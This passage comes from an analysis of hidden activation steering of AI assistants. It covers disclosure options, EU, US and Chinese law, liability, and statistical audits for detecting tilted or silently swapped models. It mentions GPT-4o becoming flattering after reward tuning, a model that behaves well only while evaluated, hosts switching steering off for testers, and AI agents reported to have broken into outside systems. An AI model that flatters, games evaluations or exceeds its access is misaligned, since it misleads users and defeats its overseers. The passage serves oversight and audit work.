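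That last item could uncover a host's steering vector if an agency thought to ask about it. If the agency asked only for the system prompt, a vendor could provide a complete and accurate one while also steering the model. More broadly, GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that government customers may want proof that a model is neutral, but that a company may not follow its own published process, outsiders may struggle to interpret the evidence, and some of it may be too sensitive to release. These rules also protect only the agencies that buy the model, and a member of the public using the same model has no contract to rely on.

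### Whether steering differs from training

It is reasonable to argue that steering deserves no special rule. Users can't see the training data, people's ratings of draft answers or the reward that the developer optimised, and all of these shape every answer. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became excessively flattering, which OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged. Users received no warning that the assistant would agree with them more. If a company may change a model's character like this without a notice beside the answer, it seems odd to require one for a small steering vector.

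The usual reply is that a host can switch steering on after a model has passed its evaluations, aim it at particular users, and remove it before anyone investigates. Outside testers of a released model are exposed to any slant the company trained into it, but with steering they may be using a different system from the public under the same name. Camargo adds that a finding such as "model X has bias Y" is incomplete without the date and the configuration, because the host may have changed the configuration since.

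This reply is right about the danger, but a host can also cause it by changing which weights it serves. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI has also routed sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, and it says ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. A host can similarly add or remove small add-ons to the weights, which Anthropic listed alongside prompts and steering vectors as possible methods for its Fable 5 safeguard.

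Steering a model's activations is probably not morally different from changing its weights. A paid preference that a developer trains into a model deceives buyers just as much as one that a host adds later, and it is harder to undo. The practical distinction is between the system that evaluators tested and the one that users get. A disclosure rule could apply to any significant change that a company makes after evaluation, or makes for some users and not others. A rule that covered only steering vectors would be easy to avoid, since a company could get much the same result with another method.

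GPT-4o's flattery also differs from a deliberate tilt because it was a side effect of OpenAI trying to produce answers that people liked. A company can't disclose a side effect before noticing it, but a company that steers its assistant towards a sponsor knows about the steering from the start.

### Three ways to disclose and three kinds of change

If a company uses a steering vector to make its assistant terser, a general disclosure like OpenAI's note about its personality prompt seems sufficient. Users would learn nothing new from a notice beside every answer after the first day, and they might start ignoring notices that matter. An outside auditor could still be useful, because a vector labelled "concise" might also remove the caveats from financial advice. The company could no longer describe this as just a tone adjustment if it increased the vector's strength for users who were about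 to buy something.

It is harder to decide what to tell users about a secret safeguard. As the Fable 5 case showed, general disclosure leaves people guessing which answers the safeguard has changed, while per-response disclosure helps people who are probing the safeguard find where it starts to apply.

A company could disclose its steering to auditors in confidence instead of publishing the details. The auditors could examine the classifier, count how many innocent requests it caught, and report whether the company kept to its stated purpose. Arrangements for this kind of access are starting to appear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that would work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols include a secure environment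 on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. Goodfire has sold hosted steering, so at least one of the four knows the technique well. However, the announced subjects do not include commercial or political neutrality, and an auditor who looks only at safeguards might never see a vector that the advertising team had requested.

Auditors also don't help the person whose innocent request the classifier has flagged. A notice sent a week later would at least let that person redo the work, and anyone probing the safeguard would get feedback much more slowly. For most safeguards, a visible refusal is still simpler. The case for secrecy is strongest where evading the safeguard would be catastrophic, but even there, withholding the answer would be safer than giving a degraded one that looks normal.

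Buyers need to know about a paid product preference while they are reading the recommendation, so neither general nor confidential disclosure is enough. The American guides and the European advertising rules are also meant to ensure this. Camargo proposes a similar principle, that users should be able to tell sponsored influence apart from what the assistant would otherwise have said. Users can't separate the two sentence by sentence when a company uses a steering vector, because the vector and the rest of the model produce each word together. The most the company can honestly say is that a named sponsor paid to influence the answer as a whole.

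Even that may not protect people much, since the warning and labels in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no clear effect. Keeping paid influence out of the answer, as OpenAI promises to do, is therefore better for users than labelling it. Confidential auditing would suit that promise, because an auditor with access to the serving system could check that no advertiser's vector was running without the company having to publish its prompts or code. Camargo suggests signed records of the configuration for this purpose, so that the auditor could also tell whether anything changed after the visit.

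## Laws against manipulative and deceptive techniques

The EU bans manipulative AI only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Most hidden steering would probably not meet that threshold. Consumer protection law in both Europe and the United States has a lower threshold, so it is better suited to paid recommendations. A political slant that nobody paid for is the hardest case, and in the United States the Constitution may well protect it.

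### The elements of Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. A violation has several elements, and a regulator has to establish all of them:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
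- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

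The term "subliminal" fits hidden steering poorly. Most of the Commission's examples are things people can't consciously perceive, such as images flashed too quickly to register. Steering is hidden inside the model, but the user reads every word of the result. The Commission's example of misdirection comes closer. In misdirection, a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content, and an answer about regulation that dwells on compliance costs does roughly the same.

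"Purposefully manipulative" fits better. It covers techniques designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, even if the company intends no harm. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by openness, since persuasion involves explaining what the system is trying to achieve. A host that keeps its steering secret would have trouble showing that it is lawful persuasion.

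A deceptive technique involves false or misleading information. The invented quotations in Tam's steered completions might qualify, although the Commission generally excuses incidental errors if the company has warned users and taken precautions. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques also include a system that learns to recognise evaluations and behaves well until they end. A host could produce the same behaviour by switching off a steering vector for users it suspected of being testers.

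The impairment has to be substantial, but it can affect beliefs and opinions as well as purchases. The Commission adds that an informed decision requires knowing how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Users of a secretly steered assistant never know this. But their lack of knowledge can't be sufficient on its own, because then the requirement of a substantial impairment would have no effect.

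Regulators normally consider the average member of the affected group and need only show that the technique can distort behaviour. When manipulation is personalised, they can look at particular individuals instead. This would matter if a host varied the steering strength α by user.

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on factors such as severity, duration, the victims' vulnerability and the number of people affected. But the European Commission also requires the effect on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", and it says the prohibitions should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

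### Penalties and enforcement

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2, 2025, and the penalties for violating it since August 2, 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate, lower tier of fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to €15 million or 3 percent.

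National authorities were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission's AI Office gained new enforcement powers in August, and its remit now includes prohibited practices as well as general-purpose models. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected violation within that remit.

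As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a company under Article 5(1)(a). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The publicly known requests are about other problems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems.

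The procedure for fines was also unfinished in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A long limit would help with hidden steering, which might be discovered only years later.

### A slight political slant

Suppose a host makes an assistant with 40 million users in one country slightly more favourable to one party. The technique is secret and deliberate, so the first element is arguably met. The case would probably still fail because the effect on each person is too small. In Kalla's field experiment, eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed opinion, and it would be hard to call so small a change a substantial impairment of the average user's judgement.

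Harm is an even bigger obstacle. The slant might change some people's votes, but voting for another party is not an injury or a financial loss. The Commission also recognises broader harm to society, but mainly as compounding harm to individuals.

Camargo points out that tiny effects on individuals can add up across a large population. The Act's wording gives this argument some support because it mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". A lawyer could argue that an electorate is such a group and that a distorted election harms it.

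The Commission's guidelines support the opposite reading. If the effect on individuals must always be significant, 40 million trivial effects can't add up to a serious harm, though scale can make a serious harm worse. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could reject that reading. Until one does, a slight slant seems likely to be lawful under Article 5.

### A steered preference for a costly loan

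Suppose users ask an assistant how to borrow €10,000 over five years, and a steering vector makes it favour a loan at 14 percent interest when a comparable one is available at 9 percent. The monthly payment is about €233 instead of €208, so the 14 percent loan costs roughly €1,500 more in total.

If the vector raises the more expensive loan's share of recommendations from 30 to 36 percent, and everyone follows the advice, six borrowers in every hundred lose €1,500. The average loss across all borrowers is €90. A small average effect can thus conceal a substantial effect on a few people. Article 5 can address this more easily than the political slant, because significant harm need only be reasonably likely and a regulator doesn't have to identify the six borrowers.

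The size of the loss would decide the case, and it would have to be judged against the borrower's finances, since an extra €1,500 may be a disaster for someone already behind on the rent but only an annoyance to a well-paid borrower. Recital 29 of the Act protects ordinary advertising that complies with the law, but a secret paid preference probably doesn't comply.

Article 5(1)(b), a companion ban, may be more useful here. It prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which the European Commission says can include over-indebtedness. A regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but need not show that people's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes.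 A host that increased the steering strength α for users in debt would be doing much the same. The ban would fit less well if the host used the same α for everyone, because it would not be targeting users in debt.

### A companion that keeps a lonely user talking

In the third case, a companion app adds a vector that makes the character warmer and sadder whenever a lonely adult tries to say goodnight. Loneliness alone doesn't bring the user under Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission considers it something anyone may experience. Article 5(1)(a) can still apply.

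Two of the Commission's examples are close to this case. In one, the ban applies to a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. In the other, a humanlike design makes users more engaged without causing serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so the ban does not apply. Whether the ban covers this case therefore depends on whether the steering caused, or was likely to cause, serious psychological harm.

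Causation would be hard to prove. A lonely person may get worse for reasons unrelated to the app, and a company isn't responsible for outside factors that it couldn't foresee. The best evidence might be any test in which the company compared users who had the vector with users who didn't. Such a test could show whether the users with the vector slept less or saw fewer friends, if anyone recorded those things.

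Each extra conversation is a small effect, like each nudge towards a political party, but the effects of extra conversations build up in one person. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate over time and that short, reversible effects may be significant if they happen often. Article 5 is much better suited to many small effects on the same user than to a single small effect on each of many users.

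### European consumer law and the Digital Services Act

A practice can be unlawful under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive without causing significant harm. A misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results.

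The steered loan would very likely break these rules, whether or not €1,500 is a significant loss. The companion app may break them too. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so a regulator could act without proving psychological damage. The political slant is generally outside the directive, which covers dealings between businesses and consumers.

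If a party paid for the slant, the EU's political advertising rules would apply. These rules require labels. Advertisers also need a person's explicit consent to use their data for online targeting, and they may not profile people using sensitive categories such as political opinion. A host that a party paid to vary α according to each user's inferred politics would probably violate these rules.

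Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. An assistant that answers people privately may not count as an online platform. The article was written with misleading buttons and obstructive menus in mind, so it would cover steering only if a court accepted that an assistant's wording is part of its interface. It also doesn't apply to conduct that the unfair practices directive or data protection law already covers, so it adds little in the loan and companion cases.

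The Act's rules for the largest services are more promising for the political case. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to its list of services under stricter supervision, making it the first AI chatbot on the list. Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Because the duty covers effects on society, nobody has to find an individual victim. But it is a duty to manage risk, and it doesn't ban slanted answers. It also doesn't apply to smaller assistants, and a service listed only as a search engine has the risk duties but isn't subject to Article 25.

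### Deception under American federal law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent or actual injury. An assistant that recommends a costly loan without revealing that the lender paid to be favored fits this definition well.

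The companion app would be deceptive if its maker advertised it as good for users' wellbeing while tuning it to keep them awake. Without such advertising, the agency could still argue that the practice is unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Hidden steering is hard to avoid because users don't know about it. Under the agency's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. The European Commission's position on individual effects is nearly the opposite.

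The ban on unfair practices in section 5 of the FTC Act might not cover a political slant, because the injury it requires is usually to people's money or health. A deception claim is more plausible if a company sold its assistant as politically neutral while secretly steering it, since that could deceive customers who chose it for its neutrality. If the company made no such promise, section 5 probably wouldn't cover the slant.

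Enforcement has limits as well. The FTC usually can't collect civil penalties for a first violation of section 5, private individuals can't sue under it, and banks are outside the agency's jurisdiction. The FTC has also become more cautious about acting against AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews.

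### State laws and Chinese rules

Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, identifies California's SB 243, a New York statute and Connecticut's SB 5 as the laws that most restrict companion chatbots. California's law lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator. However, the California and New York laws mainly require companies to remind people that they are talking to software and to respond properly to signs of suicidal thinking. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of SB 243 that would have limited the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. A company that used a steering vector only to prolong conversations with adults could comply with both the California and New York laws.

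Texas bans AI manipulation, but the ban covers only systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. California's older bot law covers influencing votes and sales, but only when a bot misleads people about being a bot. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to addressing hidden commercial influence, because it requires the chatbots to identify any advertisement they make during a conversation.

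Mills also lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million European privacy fine among the recent actions against companion platforms. Private lawsuits and data protection law seem to have had more effect on these companies so far than laws specifically about manipulation.

China's rules address hidden influence more directly. Its 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms forbids companies to use these algorithms to lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or to manipulate rankings or search results to influence public opinion. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike AI that would ban emotional traps and forbid companies to make psychological control or dependence a design goal. The companion app would clearly violate that proposal, even if it had not caused serious harm.

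China's 2023 rules on generative AI, however, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" rather than political neutrality. One of Camargo's hypothetical cases is a government that requires assistants to frame selected policy questions in an approved way. A company could use activation steering to comply, in which case the hidden slant would be legally required.

### Free-speech objections in the United States

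One reason to be wary of letting officials decide which answers are neutral is that they could impose their own slant. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, and said the government may not interfere with private speech just to achieve a better balance of views. A developer could argue that writing answers is at least as expressive as arranging other people's posts. It could also argue that it shouldn't have to disclose its steering vectors, since newspapers don't have to disclose their editorial strategy.

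One reply is that a chatbot's words may not be anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

This reply is weaker for a deliberate slant than for ordinary output. Nobody chooses the slant a model picks up from its training data, but engineers who build a vector to favour a party have chosen a message, so the result looks more like an editorial. The most deliberate political steering may therefore have the strongest constitutional defence, although users would probably find it the most objectionable.

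Commercial steering is easier to regulate because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Disclosure rules are also more likely than bans to survive a court challenge. American courts have upheld requirements to include factual, uncontroversial information in advertising and to reveal who pays for election messages. A law that made companies disclose "biased" answers would lead to disputes over what counts as bias, whereas whether a company used a vector built from partisan text is a question of fact. Courts might still object to compelled disclosure outside advertising.

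### Who is liable when several companies are involved

The AI Act assigns responsibility to providers, which put a system on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one under their authority. The roles of developer, host and operator don't correspond exactly to these two. An operator that sells a shopping assistant under its own brand is probably its provider, even if another company trained the model. The European Commission says each company should take the measures that its role and control over the system allow.

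If the operator orders a steering vector and the host applies it, the operator is the obvious target for enforcement. The operator remains responsible even if it hires a contractor to run the system. A host that knows what the vector is for may also be liable.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the host secretly adds a vector for a sponsor. The operator's name is on the product, and Article 5 covers harmful effects that the operator did not intend. But the operator could reasonably argue that it could not foresee or control the change. The host has taken over part of the decision about how the system is used, which resembles the Commission's description of a deployer's authority. The host is therefore the more natural party to hold responsible, though the Act doesn't mention this situation.

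The host probably wouldn't take on the duties of a model developer. In its 2025 guidance on general-purpose models, the Commission suggests that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Finding a steering vector takes almost no computing power, even if the vector changes the model's answers a great deal.

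A developer that steers a model it serves to operators is responsible for that steering. If another company does the steering, the developer's duties are more limited. It should build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse and prohibit banned practices in its terms. It has little control over open weights once people have downloaded them, but Article 5 still applies to systems released under a free licence. It also applies to developers based outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU.

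The Act leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss, so they could help the companion app's user but not the borrower. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, and this might apply to a host that adds a hidden vector. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product is defective if it refuses, which would help someone who has only a transcript.

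In the United States, an operator can be liable for a deceptive recommendation even if it didn't mean to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission has also sometimes pursued companies that gave others the means to deceive. Contracts can settle which company eventually pays, but they don't stop a regulator from pursuing the others. An operator that uses another company's servers would be wise to require the host to report any change it makes to the model's activations.

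## Detecting a tilt by comparing answers from outside

An outsider who asks about the right subject can detect a modest tilt with about two thousand answers. If the host steers only a small share of conversations and the outsider doesn't know which, detection takes millions of answers. In either case, the outsider usually can't tell from the answers alone whether a steering vector, a hidden prompt or the model's training caused the tilt.

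### Designing the audit

Suppose a consumer group suspects that a shopping assistant favours laptops from brand A. The group should test a narrow topic, such as cheap laptops for students, because averaging over many topics would dilute a tilt that affects only one of them. It should also decide in advance how to score the answers and how many to collect, because anyone who checks a hundred measures afterwards will find a few that look suspicious by chance.

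The group then writes mirrored prompts, which are identical except that two names are swapped. Camargo suggests asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then brand B with brand A, to see whether it prefers the same brand both times. But it might do so because that brand makes better laptops. A stricter version would attach two invented specification sheets to the brand names and swap them, so that each brand gets each sheet equally often. Any remaining preference is for the name. Similarly, an auditor could ask for an assessment of a Republican governor who raised the sales tax by one point, then of a Democratic governor who did the same.

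Even a clear preference for a name doesn't prove that anyone intervened, because models can favour famous brands without steering, as *Incumbent Advantage* found. The group therefore needs something to compare the assistant with.

| Compare the assistant with | Tilts this can reveal | Tilts this misses |
|---|---|---|
| A reference model | Those that the host or operator added | Those that the reference model shares |
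| Its own answers from an earlier date | Those that began in between | Those present from the start |
| Its answers to another account | Those that depend on the user | Those that affect everyone equally |

The group can download an open-weight model and run its own reference, but it can't do this with a closed model. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test for resellers of closed models, with the developer's official service as the reference. The test works if the reseller added the tilt. If the developer added it, both services may contain the same vector, in which case the comparison will show no difference. This gap is serious because the developer of a closed model is the company best placed to steer it.

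Next, the group sends the same prompts to both systems many times, starting a new conversation each time. It should alternate between the systems, so that a software update halfway through doesn't affect only one batch. Repeated questions about laptops might alert the host, which could switch the vector off for that account. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk in a related test by sending ordinary user questions, each only once. A brand audit can similarly vary its wording and spread the questions over several accounts, though it still has to ask about laptops.

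Scoring is easy for brands, because a script can record which laptop the assistant recommends first. Political slant requires human or model raters, who shouldn't know which system wrote each answer. Camargo proposes an automatic measure for competing framings, such as regulation as protection and regulation as a burden. A separate model converts each answer, and a description of each framing, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then calculates:

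ΔS = average of [cos(answer, framing 1) − cos(answer, framing 2)]

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists point in more similar directions. If ΔS is higher for the assistant than for the reference model, the assistant leans more towards the first framing. The measure takes little compute, but it could reflect an answer's vocabulary rather than its opinion. An answer arguing that companies exaggerate their compliance costs uses many of the same words as one complaining about those costs.

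### Measuring the difference

A standard measure of how far apart two systems are is total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. In the earlier laptop example, steering raised brand A from 30 to 36 percent of top recommendations, while brand B fell from 40 to about 36.6 percent and brand C from 30 to about 27.4 percent. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, or (0.06 + 0.034 + 0.026) / 2 = 0.06.

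The distance also limits what anyone can learn from one answer. An auditor who sees a single top recommendation, equally likely to come from the steered or the unsteered system, can guess its source correctly at most (1 + 0.06) / 2 = 53 percent of the time. Reading one transcript closely is therefore almost useless for finding a tilt of this size, unless the steering also changed something else in the text.

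An auditor with access to token probabilities could calculate the distance directly, but many commercial services return only text. Counting whole answers doesn't work either, because two batches of long answers from the same model will have hardly any exact matches. The measured distance would be close to 1 even if nothing had changed. The auditor has to sort the answers into a few categories, such as which brand is listed first, and compare each category's share of the two batches. Sorting can hide differences within a category but can't create new ones, so the true distance over categories is a lower bound on the distance over full texts.

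Even two identical systems would show some distance by chance, typically around 0.03 with three brands and 960 answers from each system. To estimate the effect of chance, the auditor runs a permutation test, mixing the two batches of answers, splitting them at random many times, and checking how often a random split produces a distance at least as large as the measured one.

### How many answers it takes

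To compare two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each system is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 30 and 36 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2304) / 0.06² ≈ 960

The group needs about 960 answers from the assistant and another 960 from the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million output tokens, so 1,920 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $10. The figure of 960 assumes that the answers are independent, so the group should use many differently worded prompts and send the same set to both systems. Asking one question 960 times would reveal little about how the assistant answers questions about laptops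 in general.

If the tilt acts on only one in a hundred of the sampled prompts, the average difference falls from 6 percentage points to 0.06. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the number of answers needed from each system rises roughly ten-thousandfold, to about 9 million. At the same price, the output would cost around $92,000. A government could afford that, but few hosts would let one customer ask 9 million questions about shopping. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been even harder to find this way because it affected only about 3 in 10,000 requests.

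Testing each topic separately takes far fewer answers. If the prompts fall into a hundred topics and the host steers only one of them, the auditor can run a hundred small tests, each with a stricter threshold to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent. Each topic then needs about 2,300 answers from each system, or 230,000 in total, 40 times fewer than 9 million. But this works only if the auditor's topics match the host's. If a vector acts only when someone mentions a deadline, its effect would be spread thinly across all hundred topics.

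Steering only some users can make detection easier or harder. If a host steers only the more persuadable half of its users, as in the earlier example, brand A's share is 42 percent for them and 30 percent for everyone else. An auditor with accounts in both groups would need only about 250 answers from each, because the gap is twice as wide. But accounts with blank histories may all be placed in the unsteered half, and building realistic profiles takes longer than sending prompts. A difference between accounts could also come from ordinary personalisation.

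### An audit of ideological change

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect changes in an assistant's political or religious outlook over time. For each topic, they had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions that might reveal someone's outlook. They collected a batch of answers from the assistant, changed its system prompt to simulate an intervention, and collected another batch. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers. Kröger and Barkett then averaged the lists in each batch, measured how similar the two averages were, and used a permutation test to decide whether the batches differed by more than chance would explain.

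In the religious experiment, the changed prompts gave the model a faith, for example by telling it that it was a Christian who believed the Bible. In the political experiment, they gave it a belief in a particular conspiracy theory and told it to let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general, not the conspiracy. With GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the method classified 95 to 98 percent of pairs correctly for religion and 98 to 100 percent for politics. It also classified all 50 pairs correctly with Grok 4's long published prompt, although every altered pair in that test used the same conservative Christian revision.

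Across the experiments, the method missed 10 of 454 altered pairs and raised 5 false alarms on 196 unaltered ones. These are impressive results for a test that needs only text. The conspiracy experiment is particularly encouraging because it suggests an auditor might detect a tilt without guessing its exact subject.

The interventions were strong, however. Giving a model a new identity probably changes its answers far more than moving one brand from 30 to 36 percent. Kröger and Barkett tested only system prompts and did not measure how accuracy falls as the change gets smaller. The false alarm rate is also optimistic, because the unaltered pairs used the same prompt twice. A real assistant changes often for ordinary reasons, and earlier work with the same method showed that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger an alarm. An alarm means only that the answers changed, so someone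 still has to read them to find out whether they moved towards a political position.

### Tests for silently changed models

A larger body of research deals with hosts, which can save money by secretly serving a smaller or compressed model under the name of a better one. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin formalised detecting this as model equality testing, in which an auditor collects answers from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, then tests whether they could have come from the same distribution. Most of the newer tests are cheaper to run or harder for a host to recognise.

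Zhu and colleagues send each question once to the suspect service and a hundred times to a copy of the model that they run themselves. They score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the copy, then rank the suspect answer among the hundred. If the models are the same, the suspect answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over a hundred questions the ranks should spread evenly. The test was good at detecting hidden prompts that disable a model's safeguards. Its detection rate, averaged over shares of altered answers from none to all, was between 86 and 90 percent. For two models compressed to 8 bits per number, the average was about 5 percent, no better than the false alarm rate. A small tilt could be similarly hard to detect.

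*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference model. It searches for very short prompts after which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely next word. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and an answer that alternated between the two words settles on one. The total variation distance between the old and new answers rises from about 0 to 0.5, so a few samples are enough to detect the change. In controlled tests, the method ranked a model given a single step of extra training as more likely to have changed than an unmodified one 87 percent of the time.

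Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. One was a switch to an entirely different model, which the host confirmed in its public changelog. Hourly checks would cost around 52 cents per service per year. Such monitoring is useful because people can miss large changes. In 2025, infrastructure faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

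A steering vector that is always on would probably break some of these ties, since it changes the scores after every prompt. But if the host adds the vector only to conversations about laptops or elections, a near-meaningless test prompt won't trigger it. The test by Miao and colleagues has the same limitation. They ask a service five questions, 50 times each, that involve picking from a list of options such as letters, numbers or colours, and compare the pattern of choices with the official service's. The test clearly separated 16 models from one another, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. However, these choices provide little evidence of how a model treats a political party.

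These sensitive tests also react to harmless changes. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added a neutral system prompt or slightly changed the settings. Some of these changes made three of the four models fail audits often, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent. A host that only added "You are a helpful assistant" could therefore look as suspicious as one that added a political vector.

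Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to avoid false alarms from ordinary changes to a service. They use the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each answer is, then adjust a single temperature value until the batch as a whole looks normal. This removes most of the effect of ordinary changes, which usually shift all the answers together. The test then counts the remaining outliers, which include answers from a substitute model. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test raised an alarm at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent.

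The adjustment that makes this test fair to honest hosts might also help a dishonest one. A weak vector applied to every answer shifts the whole batch, as an ordinary setting does, so the adjustment could cancel it out. But the test still flagged one service that openly added its own system prompt, catching it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

No published study appears to have tried any of these tests on a steered model. Researchers have tried them on substitution, compression, extra training, random noise in the weights and hidden prompts, so how well they would detect steering is a guess. Finding out would be fairly easy, because political steering vectors already exist for open models. Someone could run each test on a model with such a vector at several strengths, first with the vector always on and then with it active only for political questions.

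### When most alarms are false

Some auditors might prefer to have a model read individual conversations and flag the manipulative ones. If tilted answers are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct, known as precision, is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 0.1 percent of answers are tilted, and a detector catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are tilted, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary answers, so only 95 of the 5,090 flagged answers, about 2 percent, are tilted.

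Real detectors have done worse than this imaginary one. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, built a test set of 4,000 prompts covering ten kinds of hidden influence, including commercial and political manipulation. They used prompts and simple rules to make two small models manipulate users on certain topics and answer normally on the rest, with half the cases of each type. Ten larger models from 2025 then judged the answers under two conditions. The researchers told each judge what kind of manipulation to look for in one condition, and asked only whether there was any in the other.

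| Judge | False alarms when told the kind | Missed when told the kind | False alarms when not told | Missed when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

None of the ten judges kept both error rates at or below 5 percent in either condition. Without a description, o3 missed more than half the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two thirds of the innocent ones. Newer models may be better judges, but the manipulation in this test was deliberately obvious and contained in a single answer, so a subtle tilt should be harder for any judge to spot.

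Srivastav and colleagues also calculated how precision falls as manipulation becomes rarer. For one category, GPT-4.1 caught 99 percent of cases with a false alarm rate of 24 percent. The paper gives an example with 5 true cases and 243 false alarms in 1,000 answers, a precision of 2 percent. It calls this 5 percent prevalence, but 5 in 1,000 is 0.5 percent. At 5 percent, the same formula gives a precision of about 18 percent. Precision therefore falls less suddenly than the paper suggests, though an auditor would still spend most of their time on false alarms.

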